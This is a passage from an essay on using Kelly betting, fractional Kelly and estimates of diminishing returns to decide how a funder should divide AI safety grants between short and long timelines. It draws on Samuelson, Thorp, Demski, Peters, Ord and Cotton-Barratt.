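This seems to contradict Baker and McHale, and the comments on *Never Go Full Kelly* contain a long argument about it. The post uses their model to argue that any uncertainty about the probability should reduce the stake. Abram, a commenter, replies that a bettor's best estimate already includes that uncertainty. If utility is logarithmic and the best estimate is 60%, the Kelly stake for 60% is right, however doubtful the estimate. The post's author answers that overestimates do more harm than underestimates, and that a bettor can be well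 calibrated and still very uncertain.

In the example of the coin with scattered estimates, the coin lands heads 60% of the time when the bettor estimates 70%. The 70% is an uncorrected estimate from a noisy method, and a bettor who knows how noisy the method is should not believe it. In the reverse case, the bettor always estimates 60%, and the coin's true chance is equally likely to be 50% or 70%. This bettor is just as ignorant of the true chance, but coins with a 60% estimate do land heads 60% of the time, so full Kelly is the best strategy.

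Abram is therefore right about beliefs, and Baker and McHale are right about raw estimates. Metel's race results fit this explanation. One strategy averaged each horse's chance of winning over all plausible versions of the model before applying the Kelly formula. This changed the probabilities by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, and the final bankroll was 1,044 instead of 1,038.

A funder who is unsure about timelines should ask whether its probability is too high or too low. Doubt about the probability is a reason to move money only if the funder can answer that question.

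### Estimates that are too extreme

Funders often overestimate the proposal they choose because they choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose ten proposals for urgent research are equally good, and the funder's estimate of each one's value has a typical error of 50%. The proposal that looks best will, on average, look 77% better than it is. This effect, called the optimiser's curse, applies to anyone who compares uncertain options and picks the one that looks best, even if each estimate is unbiased. It also affected the sports bettors, who bet on the outcomes where their model's probabilities most exceeded the bookmaker's.

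The curse distorts the split between timelines if the funder searches harder on one side. Suppose it compares the best of those ten urgent proposals with its only proposal for slow work, and all eleven are equally good. The urgent work will seem to have an impact weight of 1.77, and the funder will give it 54% of the money instead of 40%. A larger search needs a larger correction. *The Axiomatic Trader* (Li 2026) reduces the apparent return of the best trading strategy by an amount that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number tried. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises this deduction by 73%.

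Li also derives how much to shrink a single noisy estimate. Suppose the true edges of different bets are scattered around zero with variance s², and the bettor's estimates have an error with variance τ². In units where the bet itself has a variance of 1, the Kelly stake equals the estimated edge. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of that, the average growth is approximately

f s² − ½ f² (s² + τ²)

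The first term is small when true edges are small, because most of the apparent edges are then noise. The second is the cost of the swings, and estimation error adds to it because it makes the stakes larger. Growth is highest at

f = s² / (s² + τ²)

If the errors are as large as the true differences between bets, the right bet is exactly half Kelly, and full Kelly has an average growth of zero. If the errors are larger, full Kelly loses money, as it did in basketball and football.

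The same factor applies to a funder's impact weights. Suppose the funder estimates that money does four times as much good if AI comes soon. From experience, it thinks the true difference between scenarios is typically a factor of two in either direction, and that its estimates are typically off by a factor of two as well. The two variances are then equal on a logarithmic scale, so the funder should move its estimate halfway towards equal weights on that scale, from 4 to 2. With a 40% chance of "soon" and log utility, the share of the budget going to "soon" falls from 73% to 57%.

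Li warns against making this correction twice. Betting a fraction of Kelly on a raw estimate is the same as betting full Kelly on the corrected estimate. A funder who has already reduced its impact weight from 4 to 2 should use the 57/43 split without a further discount for uncertainty.

### Learning, correlation and ambiguity

Doubt also matters if the funder can learn something before it commits all the money. A funder with log utility that gives equal weight to probabilities of 20% and 60% would give up about 8% of its budget to find out which is right. A funder that is sure of 40% would pay nothing, because it has nothing to learn. Both should choose the same split if they must choose today, but the first has a reason to keep some flexibility.

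A funder with $100 million who is waiting to learn whether the probability of short timelines is 20% or 60% can commit most of the money now. The best split between "soon" and "later" is 20/80 if the probability is 20% and 60/40 if it is 60%. In either case, at least $20 million belongs in "soon" and at least $40 million in "later", so the funder needs to hold back only the other $40 million. The risk is that AI arrives while the funder is still waiting, when only $20 million has gone to urgent work.

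If the probability and the impact weight are correlated, the split also depends on how they vary together, because the average of their product differs from the product of their averages. Suppose that the evidence that would justify 60% would also bring governments and other funders into urgent work, leaving "soon" with an impact weight of 1. If 20% is right, few others will fund that work, and the weight is 2. The average product is then (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2)/2 = 0.5, and the split against an unweighted "later" is 45/55. Multiplying the average probability of 40% by the average weight of 1.5 instead gives 0.6 and an even split. If the correlation ran the other way, the average product would be 0.7 and the split 54/46, so this kind of doubt can raise the stake on "soon" as well as lower it.

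Some people also dislike unknown probabilities for their own sake, which economists call ambiguity aversion. They would rather bet on drawing red from an urn with exactly 40 red balls in 100 than from one with somewhere between 20 and 60, even if their best guess for the second urn is 40. A funder with this aversion could choose the split with the best expected value under the least favourable probability in the credible range. With log utility, equal weights and a range from 20% to 60%, the funder would split the money evenly, because any other split does worse than an even one at either 20% or 60%.

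At a best estimate of 40%, this caution wastes only about 2% of the budget. But the split depends heavily on where the range ends. With a range from 20% to 40%, the same rule gives 40/60, and with a range from 5% to 20% it gives 20/80. In each case the funder acts on the credible probability closest to one half and ignores the rest. In sports betting, the worst-case strategy also had a lower median than fractional Kelly in every sport. A funder may accept a lower median, but ambiguity aversion is a value judgement, like moral risk aversion, and better forecasts cannot show whether it is right.

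### Half Kelly as a blend of two beliefs

Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that betting fractional Kelly is the same as betting full Kelly with a probability between one's own and the market's.

Take a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and costs m, so that m is the market's probability. A dollar spent on the contract makes a profit of (1 − m)/m if the event happens. Putting this in place of b in Kelly's formula, f = p − (1 − p)/b, gives the stake for a bettor whose own probability p is higher than m:

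f = (p − m) / (1 − m)

A bettor who stakes only a fraction λ of this bets λ(p − m)/(1 − m). Since λ(p − m) equals λp + (1 − λ)m − m, the stake is

λf = (p′ − m) / (1 − m), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m

This is the full Kelly stake for the belief p′. If p is lower than m, the bettor bets against the event, and the same steps give the same blended belief. For the coin with a 60% chance of winning at even money, the market price is 50%, so a half Kelly bettor stakes the same amount as a full Kelly bettor who believes the chance is 55%.

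The fraction λ therefore measures how much the bettor trusts its own judgement compared with the market's. If the bettor's belief rests on 20 observations and the market's on 60 others, λ should be 20/80, or a quarter. Beygelzimer and colleagues think bettors should often give the market a lot of weight. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

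They also suggest that bettors learn λ from experience, raising it when they do better than the market and lowering it when they do worse. With this method, a bettor who starts with equal weights can lose at most half the bankroll. But learning λ takes a long series of bets, and transformative AI will arrive only once, so a funder has to judge its λ from its record on other questions.

### What a grant-maker should shrink towards

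The odds give a sports bettor a market price to shrink towards, and money left in the bankroll is safe. In a horse race with fair odds, a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll in proportion to the market's probabilities gets the same amount back whichever horse wins, so holding cash is equivalent to agreeing with the market. Grants have no such price, so the funder has to choose a reference to shrink towards.

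It could use an even split, a crowd's forecast or the way other funders divide their money. Suppose the funder believes that "soon" has a 40% chance, a crowd gives it 20%, and other funders spend 60% of their money on it. If the funder has log utility and equal impact weights, and moves halfway to the reference, the results are:

| Reference | Reference share for "soon" | New split |
| --- | --- | --- |
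| Even split | 50% | 45/55 |
| Crowd forecast | 20% | 30/70 |
| Other funders' allocation | 60% | 50/50 |

Moving towards the crowd takes $10 million away from "soon", while moving towards the other funders adds $10 million. A funder therefore needs to decide what it would do if it had no opinion of its own before it can follow the advice to "be more cautious".

An even split depends on how the funder has divided the future, so it is less neutral than it looks. If the funder divides "later" into two periods, the share for "soon" falls from half to a third. An even split makes sense as a response to ambiguity, or for a funder who has no information about either scenario.

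Other funders' allocations are hard to interpret. A 60/40 split might mean they think AI has a 60% chance of coming soon. It would also be right for funders who think the chance is 43% and that money does twice as much good if AI comes soon. They may also have copied one another, or funded whatever good proposals came in.

Other funders' grants also change the value of new ones, so their heavy spending on "soon" can be a stronger reason to fund "later" than to add to "soon". Suppose they have spent $540 million on "soon" and $360 million on "later", and the funder has $100 million to add. If it treats their 60% share for "soon" as evidence and raises its own probability of "soon" from 40% to 50%, the best split of the $1 billion pool is $500 million each. "Soon" already has more than that, so the funder should give everything to "later". It should give something to "soon" only if its blended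 probability is above 54%, which requires putting more than 70% of the weight on the other funders' implied view.

A crowd forecast is the best reference for the probability because it estimates the same quantity, if the crowd and the funder define transformative AI the same way. But the forecast contains no information about impact weights, so the funder should shrink those separately, towards equality unless it has a better starting point. The funder can then compare the best split with the existing pool of funding and fill the gap. Considering other funders' grants only in this last step keeps the funder from counting them twice, once as evidence and again as competition.

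### Unspent money is also a bet

A funder that applied half Kelly literally would halve its grants and keep the rest of the money. Keeping cash is safe for a gambler, because it is worth the same whichever horse wins. But a funder's unspent money helps mainly if AI timelines are long enough for it to be spent.

Suppose the funder with $100 million thinks 40/60 is right but distrusts its estimate, so it gives $20 million to "soon" and $30 million to "later" and keeps $50 million. If AI comes soon, only the $20 million has helped. If AI comes later, the funder can add the $50 million to the $30 million. It meant to bet less on its own opinion, but it has in effect chosen a 20/80 split, the same heavy bet on long timelines as someone who gives "soon" a 20% chance. If its original estimate was right, this wastes about 10% of the budget.

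The waste is smaller if the funder can spend quickly when it sees AI coming, or if, as MacAskill expects, money can still buy useful AI labour at that point. The waste disappears if the funder counts the savings as part of its "later" budget from the start. To hold back $50 million and keep the 40/60 split, it would have to give $40 million to "soon" now and $10 million to "later".

In Forethought's essay on broad timelines, Ord says he thinks the uncertainty about timelines is very unlikely to go away until transformative AI is almost here, when it will be too late for anything but hasty responses. Waiting for certainty is therefore one of the least effective options. If he is right, the chance to learn before committing is worth much less than the 8% of the budget in the earlier example, which assumed the answer would arrive in time.

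### Broad timelines

Ord argues that the lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution over arrival dates. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that equally informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, although in a disagreement between peers the other person is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence. Many of them have broad distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading advocate of short timelines, sees only a 35% chance that AI will arrive during the American presidential term he considers most likely.

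Ord suggests that averaging several experts' distributions is a reasonable approach. For a funder, this is like averaging forecasts of 20% and 60% to get 40%. Averaging moves extreme views towards the middle, so a funder who believed 60% should spend less on "soon", one who believed 20% should spend more, and one who already believed 40% should change nothing. Broad timelines are therefore a reason for a funder to correct their probability, but not to make smaller bets after correcting it.

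The argument is weaker if the experts rely on the same evidence or have influenced one another, since three forecasts from one source contain little more information than one. The argument also gives every forecaster equal weight, though a funder may have good reason to trust some more than others. But it rules out two convenient mistakes. One is to plan only for the single most likely period, which would ignore 65% of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast. The other is to pick whichever timeline one prefers because the experts consider it possible. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also think it might not.

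Ord accepts that funders should put somewhat more into short timelines than the raw probabilities suggest, because the world is least prepared for an early arrival. He calls this hedging, and says that betting on an early arrival goes further. The proportional split makes this distinction easier to apply, because any split implies an impact weight for "soon", which is how many times as much good each doubling of funding does if AI comes soon rather than later. Hedging amounts to a weight above 1. If "soon" has a 40% chance, an even split implies a weight of 1.5, giving "soon" 57% implies a weight of 2, and giving it 90% implies a weight of 13.5. Funders who choose the 90% split but would not defend a weight that high are betting on an early arrival.

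The test works for the pool, not for a single small funder, who may be right to spend everything on urgent work if others have neglected it. It also needs a probability that the funder has already corrected. If the funders behind the 90% pool believe that "soon" has an 80% chance, the implied weight is only 2.25, and they disagree with Ord about timelines, not hedging.

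## The case against using Kelly for grants

Even a corrected Kelly stake makes sense only if the funder has a reason to follow the Kelly criterion. Kelly wrote that his gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his capital because logarithms add up over repeated bets, not because of how he values money. A funder who divides grants between short and long AI timelines doesn't win money back and can't repeat the bet, so a proportional split needs a different justification.

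### What the growth argument proves

Suppose bet number i multiplies the bankroll by Vᵢ. After n bets, the bankroll has changed from W₀ to Wₙ, and

ln(Wₙ/W₀) = ln V₁ + ln V₂ + … + ln Vₙ

If the bets are independent and all alike, the average of these terms converges with probability one to the expected value of ln V, which is the growth rate, g. If two bettors have growth rates g* and g, the ratio of their bankrolls grows roughly like e^(n(g* − g)). The Kelly stake has the highest growth rate, so the Kelly bettor almost surely ends up richer than anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction.

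Kelly left open whether someone could do better by varying the fraction. *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (Breiman, 1961) proved that this doesn't help in the long run, and that the Kelly bettor reaches a very distant target in about the shortest expected time. *Asymptotic Optimality and Asymptotic Equipartition Properties of Log-Optimum Investment* (Algoet and Cover, 1988) dropped the requirement that the bets be alike. It proved the long-run growth result for any pattern of market returns, as long as the investor uses the information available at each step.

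However, Kelly's long-run advantage can take many bets to appear. In the even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, a Kelly bettor has about a 70% chance of being ahead of a half Kelly bettor after 100 bets. Raising that chance to 95% takes more than 1,000 bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait is long for many business ventures and speculative shares, and much shorter when risk is low.

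### Why timeline grants don't fit

The growth argument applies only if the bettor can stake winnings again, which is possible with AI shares but not with grants, and can place larger bets as the bankroll grows. A commenter on *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* points out that many high-frequency traders can't double their bets when their money doubles, because their opportunities are limited in size. Their profits then add up instead of multiplying, and Kelly is no longer the best strategy. Grantmakers often have the same problem, because doubling a budget doesn't double the number of good research teams. A grantmaker with a fixed yearly budget is closer to Kelly's example of a gambler who can bet only a dollar a week, who should maximise his expected winnings.

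Timeline grants also lack the many separate outcomes that the law of large numbers requires. A funder who makes grants every year for ten years makes ten decisions, but all ten depend on the same AI arrival date. With only one outcome, there is no particular reason to expect a Kelly bettor to finish ahead. If "later" has a 60% chance, a funder who puts all $100 million on it has a 60% chance of ending up with more useful money than one who puts $60 million on it and $40 million on an earlier arrival.

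Finally, Kelly assumes there is time for another bet. A gambler who loses a Kelly stake still has most of the bankroll for the next game, but a funder who prepared for the wrong timeline may find out only when the AI arrives, and by then there may be no comparable bet left. This is a good reason to keep money for both scenarios if having none in one of them would be very bad, but that reason depends on the value of money in each scenario, not on how fast the bankroll grows.

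### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson denied that the growth theorem tells people how to bet. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson 2011, a reprint of a 1971 paper), he agrees that the Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to end up richer after enough bets. But this doesn't mean the Kelly bettor has the highest expected utility, because the rare cases in which someone else does better may matter more.

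The bet with a 60% chance of winning illustrates this. The table shows the guaranteed sum that would be worth as much as 100 such bets to someone who starts with $100:

| Curvature η | 10% stake | 20% stake (Kelly) | 40% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | $724 | $5,050 | $220,000 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | $450 | $749 | $78 |
| 2 | $276 | $100 | 1 cent |

At a curvature of 2, 100 Kelly bets are worth no more than not betting, and adding more bets doesn't help. After 1,000 bets, the Kelly bettor has about a 94% chance of being richer than someone who staked 10% each time. But at this curvature, the 1,000 Kelly bets are still worth only $100, while the 1,000 smaller bets are worth about $2.6 million. Unlucky runs become rarer as the bets continue, but they also leave the Kelly bettor much poorer, and at a curvature of 2 these losses cancel out all the gains.

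Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, a paper written almost entirely in words of one syllable. He begins by granting that the Kelly bettor will, with probability approaching one, "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk".

His 1971 paper also covers people for whom money can do only a limited amount of good and having none isn't infinitely bad. For them, betting a fixed fraction of their wealth isn't best. They should usually bet more than the Kelly fraction when poor and less when rich. A funder working on a problem that enough money could solve might be in this position.

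The main reply is *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971) by Edward Thorp, a mathematician who used the criterion to win at blackjack. Thorp "heartily" agrees with Samuelson that the conclusion Samuelson rejects is false. But he defends growth as a goal in itself for most institutional portfolio managers and for wealthy families who mainly want to accumulate money and spend little of it. That goal may suit an endowment between grants, but it doesn't suit grantmaking, where the purpose is to spend the money.

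Samuelson also objected that preferring whichever option is more likely to come out ahead can lead in circles. This could easily happen to a funder. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive by 2027, 2035 or 2045, and the funder is considering these splits of $100 million:

| Split | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $50m | $30m | $20m |
| B | $20m | $50m | $30m |
| C | $30m | $20m | $50m |

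B provides more useful money than A in two of the three scenarios, C provides more than B in two, and A provides more than C in two. A funder who always preferred the split more likely to provide more useful money could never settle on one.

Thorp answers that this can't happen when one option is almost certain to beat another. If A beats B with 99% probability, and B beats C with 99% probability, then A beats C with at least 98% probability. But reaching that near-certainty takes many bets, and timeline grants depend on a single arrival date.

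Investors who use the Kelly criterion have largely accepted the theoretical objections to it but still defend using it. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, where each bet had an average profit of 14% on the amount staked. The median Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into $17,269, but the unluckiest was left with $18. Ziemba accepts Samuelson's points and still recommends betting the Kelly amount, or a fraction of it, for long series of favourable investments. He also cites Harry Markowitz's observation that Kelly is the best rule for long games if the investor values the growth rate achieved instead of the final wealth. Philanthropists have little reason to value the growth rate itself, because the amount they can grant depends on their final wealth.

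### Do repeated bets justify Kelly?

In a similar debate on the forum LessWrong, SimonM (2021) argued in *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility* that people pay too much attention to the logarithm and too little to repetition. The post's example is a stock equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40%. It gains 5% per round on average, but one gain and one loss turn $100 into $90. An investor who keeps only 10% of their money in the stock gains about 0.8% from the same two rounds. SimonM thinks most people don't know their own utility function but do know that they want a strategy they can repeat without ruin.

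Abram Demski replied in "Kelly *is* (just) about logarithmic utility" that repetition alone can't justify Kelly's smaller stake. For independent bets, the expected value of a product is the product of the expected values. Someone who wants to maximize their average wealth should therefore make the bet with the highest expected return in every round.

Kelly's defenders often say that the criterion gives the best typical result. Demski considers a game of 100 fair coin flips in which heads returns three times the stake and tails loses it. The Kelly stake is a quarter of the bankroll. A player who starts with $100 and stakes half the bankroll on each flip ends with $100 after exactly 50 heads, $400 after 51, and $25 after 49. The last two results are each almost as likely as the first, and they average $212.50, so planning for exactly 50 heads ignores differences that matter a great deal.

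Over many bets, Kelly also gives approximately the highest median, but the median doesn't depend on how bad the worst 49% of outcomes are. A funder who maximized the median on a single timeline bet would put everything on "later" if it had a 60% chance. The median amount of useful money would then be the full $100 million, despite the 40% chance that none of it was useful.

A long series of bets might also make everyone's utility function more nearly logarithmic. Future bets do change what money is worth today. In Demski's example, someone needs $5 for a bus and has no other use for money. On its own, $2.50 is useless to them, but if they can stake it on an even-money bet, it gives them a 50% chance of the fare and is worth half as much as $5. If many bets always pushed utility towards the logarithm, Kelly would be a good rule for almost anyone with a long future.

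Demski believed this until he learned of a result by the economist Jan Mossin. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, showed that people with constant curvature can treat each period as if it were the last. When utility is a power of wealth and the returns are independent, the expected utility after two bets is

E[U(W₀V₁V₂)] = W₀^(1−η) × E[V₁^(1−η)] × E[V₂^(1−η)] / (1 − η)

The two bets appear in separate factors, so the best choice for one doesn't depend on the other, and the same is true with more bets. Someone with a curvature of 2 should therefore take the same risk with 100 rounds left as with one, and never move towards the Kelly stake. Log utility has the same property because it turns the product into a sum.

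Samuelson illustrated this in letters to Ziemba with investors named Tom, Dick and Harriet, who have curvatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. They can divide their money between cash and a stock that is equally likely to quadruple or lose three quarters of its value. Tom puts all his money in the stock, Dick half and Harriet two ninths. They should keep those fractions the same however many years remain until they retire.

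Demski accepts one argument for Kelly that doesn't depend on log utility: over many bets, no other strategy has more than an even chance of beating it. That could matter to people who want to be richer than their rivals, but donors to the same cause aren't competing with each other.

Demski still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb for individuals, because there is separate evidence that people's well-being rises roughly with the logarithm of their income. That evidence doesn't cover AI safety spending, where what matters is how much research or risk reduction the next million dollars buys.

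### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters offers a more ambitious defence of the growth argument. His approach, ergodicity economics, starts from the fact that a person lives through only one sequence of events and can't receive the average outcome of all the sequences that might have happened. An insurance company can average over thousands of customers in the same year, but a person who is ruined this year can't offset the loss with gains they might have made instead.

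SimonM uses an example from Peters's work, a stock that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% each round. After 100 rounds, an initial $100 is worth about $13,000 on average, but an investor with the expected 50 gains and 50 losses has 52 cents. As the rounds continue, the average depends on an ever smaller share of extremely lucky investors, and almost everyone else loses nearly everything. Peters concludes that people should maximise growth over time, which means maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when gains and losses multiply.

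Daniel Bernoulli proposed log utility in the eighteenth century to explain the St Petersburg paradox, in which nobody would pay a fortune to play a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected payout. Peters, in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), argues that Bernoulli unknowingly calculated the growth rate over time. Peters thinks the growth rate is a better foundation than utility, because people can choose a utility function that excuses reckless behaviour.

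His theory also predicts that people will act as if they had log utility when gains multiply their wealth, and linear utility when gains are fixed sums added to it. The participants in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) changed their behaviour between the two kinds of bet in roughly this way. A theory in which each person has one fixed utility function would not predict the change. But evidence about how people choose doesn't settle how they should choose.

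Demski finds Peters's approach interesting but arbitrary. Wealth has no stable average over time, because it can keep growing, so Peters averages the ratio of each round's wealth to the previous round's. Choosing ratios instead of differences already introduces the logarithm. Peters also has to assume that the game goes on forever, while a real person dies after a limited number of bets.

Even if Peters were right, his theory wouldn't support using Kelly for grants. Grants don't multiply the funder's wealth. If the good they do adds up from year to year, his method leads to maximising expected good, as it does for other additive gains. If everything depends on the one date when AI arrives, there is no long series of outcomes to average.

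### Finishing ahead without a utility function

Some people who like Kelly reject Demski's framing. They agree that someone who has a utility function should maximise it, and that this leads to Kelly only if the function is logarithmic. But they doubt that real people have utility functions. They favour Kelly because, after enough bets, it almost certainly leaves a person richer than a different strategy would have. They call this rank-optimising, because the aim is to rank above the other versions of oneself who faced the same bets.

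This reading avoids Samuelson's objection by giving up any claim about expected utility. It also implies that if two altruists find different bets and trust each other to help after a loss, both can size their stakes by their combined money and will probably end up with more in total. The gain comes from sharing different bets. If both bet on the same match, combining their money makes no difference because their total stake stays the same.

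Funders choosing between short and long AI timelines are all betting on the same uncertain event, so they don't get the benefit of many separate bets. With only one bet, a funder trying to finish ahead would put everything on the likelier scenario.

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* (2026) argues that Kelly stakes are too small for anyone with a safety net, whereas most critics of the criterion think they are too large. Its example is an even-money bet with a 75% chance of winning, for which the Kelly stake is half the bankroll, an amount the post says most people would find insanely aggressive. The post objects that log utility treats bankruptcy as infinitely bad, although a young doctor with no savings still has a career ahead of her. If future earnings add 20% to the bettor's wealth, the best stake rises to 60% of the money in hand. If they are worth more than that money, the bettor should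 stake all of it.

One commenter replied that anyone who consistently bets far above Kelly will eventually become poor, whatever their expected utility. The post's author answered that measuring success by a growth rate already assumes the logarithm, which is also Demski's objection to Peters. Another commenter suggested keeping log utility and counting future earnings as wealth. The author accepted either description because both lead to larger bets.

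For a timeline funder, the safety net is the money that will reach each scenario anyway. If other funders are sure to provide $20 million for "soon" and $20 million for "later", the best split of the new $100 million under log utility moves from 40/60 to 36/64. If they provide $100 million for each, the best split is 20/80, and at $200 million each, the funder should put everything on "later". The post's argument therefore leads to the same advice for grants as the small-donor argument.

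### Diminishing returns and compounding

A proportional split can still be right if returns to spending are logarithmic, even for a decision the funder makes only once. But without the growth argument, the funder has no special reason to expect returns to be exactly logarithmic.

Some of a funder's work may also compound. Suppose a funder can divide its budget each year between two ways of attracting new donors. Exactly one works each year, with a 60% chance that it is the more promising one, and the next year's budget is twice what the funder spent on the one that worked. This is the same problem as Kelly's horse race, and a 60/40 split gives the fastest long-run growth. A funder who puts everything on the more promising method every year has an 8% chance of having any budget left after five years.

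Five years is still a short run, so the funder with the 60/40 split has only about a two-thirds chance of being ahead of one that chose 80/20. The example is also about raising money, so it doesn't show how to divide money between timelines.

The growth of the field can change that split. Researchers trained today can train others, but only if there is time. Suppose the effect of money spent on "later" grows by 20% a year, making it about six times as large after ten years. Under log utility, the share going to "later" stays at 60%, as it does with better odds. But that share rises from 69% to 93% at a curvature of 0.5, and falls from 55% to 33% at a curvature of 2.

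A funder's bets can also affect its reputation, and so how much it raises later. If it spends everything on the assumption that AI will arrive soon and AI doesn't, donors may lose confidence in its judgement and give it less in the years that remain. The opposite mistake may do less damage, because if AI arrives early there may be little fundraising left to lose. Suppose a funder with $100 million expects to raise another $200 million after the early period, and an obvious misjudgement would halve that amount. It would lose as much as its whole present budget. This is a reason to limit conspicuous bets on short timelines, but the right limit depends on how donors would react, which the Kelly formula doesn't include.

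## How quickly the returns to AI safety spending fall

Splitting money between short and long timelines in proportion to their probabilities is right only if η, the curvature of the returns to AI safety spending, is about 1. A lower η favours concentrating the money, and a higher η favours dividing it almost evenly. The best-known estimates of η come from global health, so estimates for AI safety rely heavily on theory and on what funders report about their own grants.

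### When nobody knows how hard a problem is

The main argument for a curvature of 1 comes from Cotton-Barratt's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (Global Priorities Project, 2014). He assumes that money solves a problem once total spending reaches some threshold, and achieves nothing before that. For a one-off problem, such as proving a famous conjecture or building an economical fusion reactor, people may not even know the threshold's order of magnitude. As a rough test, he suggests that no tenfold range of costs should have more than a 30% chance of containing the threshold.

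He then spreads the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, from the lowest plausible cost, L, to the highest, H. The chance that a total of z dollars is enough equals the share of this range that z has covered:

ln(z/L) / ln(H/L)

The derivative of this expression is the extra chance of success from one more dollar:

1 / (z × ln(H/L))

The value of the next dollar is therefore proportional to 1/z, so the curvature is 1. Suppose a problem in AI safety could cost anything from $10 million to $100 billion to solve, with a 25% chance that the cost falls in each of the four tenfold ranges. Each doubling of total spending then adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If total spending is $1 billion, another $10 million adds about 0.11 points. At $2 billion, the same $10 million adds half as much.

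Neither failure so far nor the possibility that the problem is unsolvable changes the curvature. If the first $1 billion has not solved the problem, the two cheaper ranges are ruled out and each further doubling adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success instead of 7.5, but the value of the next dollar still falls as 1/z. A 50% chance that no solution exists halves the value of every dollar, which lowers the impact weight but leaves η at 1.

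The argument fails when people know more about the cost. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units of work, so the first 1,000 units achieve nothing. In another example, a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, so much of the probability of finishing falls at that point. Giving every child a laptop is expensive but predictable, so it doesn't fit the model at all.

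Cotton-Barratt also extends the argument from one problem to a whole field whose problems vary widely in difficulty. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that the number of first-rate scientific discoveries grew steadily while the resources for science grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern.

### Does the argument assume its conclusion?

Trammell thinks that spreading the threshold's probability evenly over a logarithmic scale is the same as assuming logarithmic returns. An even spread over another scale would give a different curve. For example, if every dollar amount up to $100 billion were equally likely to be the threshold, returns would be linear.

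How much this matters depends on how uneven the spread has to be. If each tenfold range is k times as likely to contain the threshold as the range below it, the curvature is 1 − log₁₀ k:

| Likelihood of each tenfold range, relative to the one below | Curvature η |
| --- | --- |
| 10 times (an even spread over dollars) | 0 |
| 4.2 times | 0.375 |
| 2 times | 0.7 |
| Equal | 1 |
| Half | 1.3 |
| One tenth | 2 |

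Trammell is right that ignorance alone doesn't establish a curvature of exactly 1, but a curvature far from 1 requires a fairly confident belief about the cost. At 0.375, the most expensive of the four ranges in the example would have a 77% chance of containing the threshold, and at 2, the cheapest would have a 90% chance. Someone who doesn't know the order of magnitude of the cost should use a curvature near 1, perhaps between 0.7 and 1.3.

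Cotton-Barratt also discusses the Pareto distribution, which some researchers use for problems they know almost nothing about. After z dollars have failed to solve the problem, the chance that the next dollar solves it is again proportional to 1/z. But a funder planning ahead must also allow for the chance that earlier dollars will already have solved it, which pushes the curvature above 1.

Trammell's other objection is that the good done may not grow in proportion to the number of discoveries. Even if discoveries rise with the logarithm of spending, the hundredth may matter less than the first. This objection has little force for a single decisive problem, where only the chance of solving it matters, but it is stronger for a field such as AI safety, where many partial results each reduce the danger somewhat.

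### Estimates from global health

Berger and Favaloro (2021), in *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause*, estimated a curvature (η) of 0.375 for health programmes like those recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. They fitted curves with constant η to GiveWell's projections of how much its programmes could spend at each level of cost-effectiveness. At 0.375, doubling spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%. They were quite uncertain about the projections and did not want to defend them independently.

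Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for altruists, made a rougher estimate in 2020 from three quantities. One is how many times better the best programmes against global poverty are than simply giving cash to poor people (k). The others are the amount that donors have already spent on such programmes (S) and how much more they could spend before the next dollar did no more good than cash (R). If the curvature is constant, then

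η = ln k / ln(1 + R/S)

With k at 10, his guesses for S and R gave very different answers:

| Already spent | Room for more | Curvature η |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | $100 billion | 24 |
| $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 3.3 |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 1.0 |

Dickens rejected the first row as highly implausible, which leaves a range from about 1 to over 3. This spread shows that the method can establish little without good figures for past spending. For research on existential risk, including AI safety, he adopted Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, and several people in the field independently told him it seemed about right.

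Higher figures often describe people's attitudes to their own spending. *Effective Altruism Investing Strategies* (Irlam, 2017) gives a range of 1 to 4 for personal consumption. Trammell takes a typical household's curvature, which most studies put well above 1, as a starting point for philanthropy too, though he calls his arguments for this very weak. They are weaker still for AI safety, because grants there pay for research and policy work and don't directly raise anyone's living standards.

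The estimate also depends on how long the funder has to spend the money. *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021) reported that GiveWell expected to hold back about $110 million, roughly a fifth of the money it raised that year, because the programmes it could have funded immediately were much less cost-effective than those it expected to find over the next few years. Christiano argued in 2013 that a second million dollars does much less good than the first if the donor must spend it at once, but that the gap narrows if the donor has time to look for a good use.

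A funder preparing for transformative AI within two or three years has little time, so the returns to urgent work probably fall faster than the returns to slower work. Using a single η for both scenarios is therefore a simplification. The first grants for short timelines could still be the best available, but a funder with a large budget would run out of good ones sooner than under long timelines.

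### Holding other people's spending fixed

The 0.375 estimate describes what happens when spending on GiveWell's programmes grows and everything else stays the same. Trammell argues that this understates the curvature that matters to an investor, because other spending on health may also fall when a market crash cuts donors' spending.

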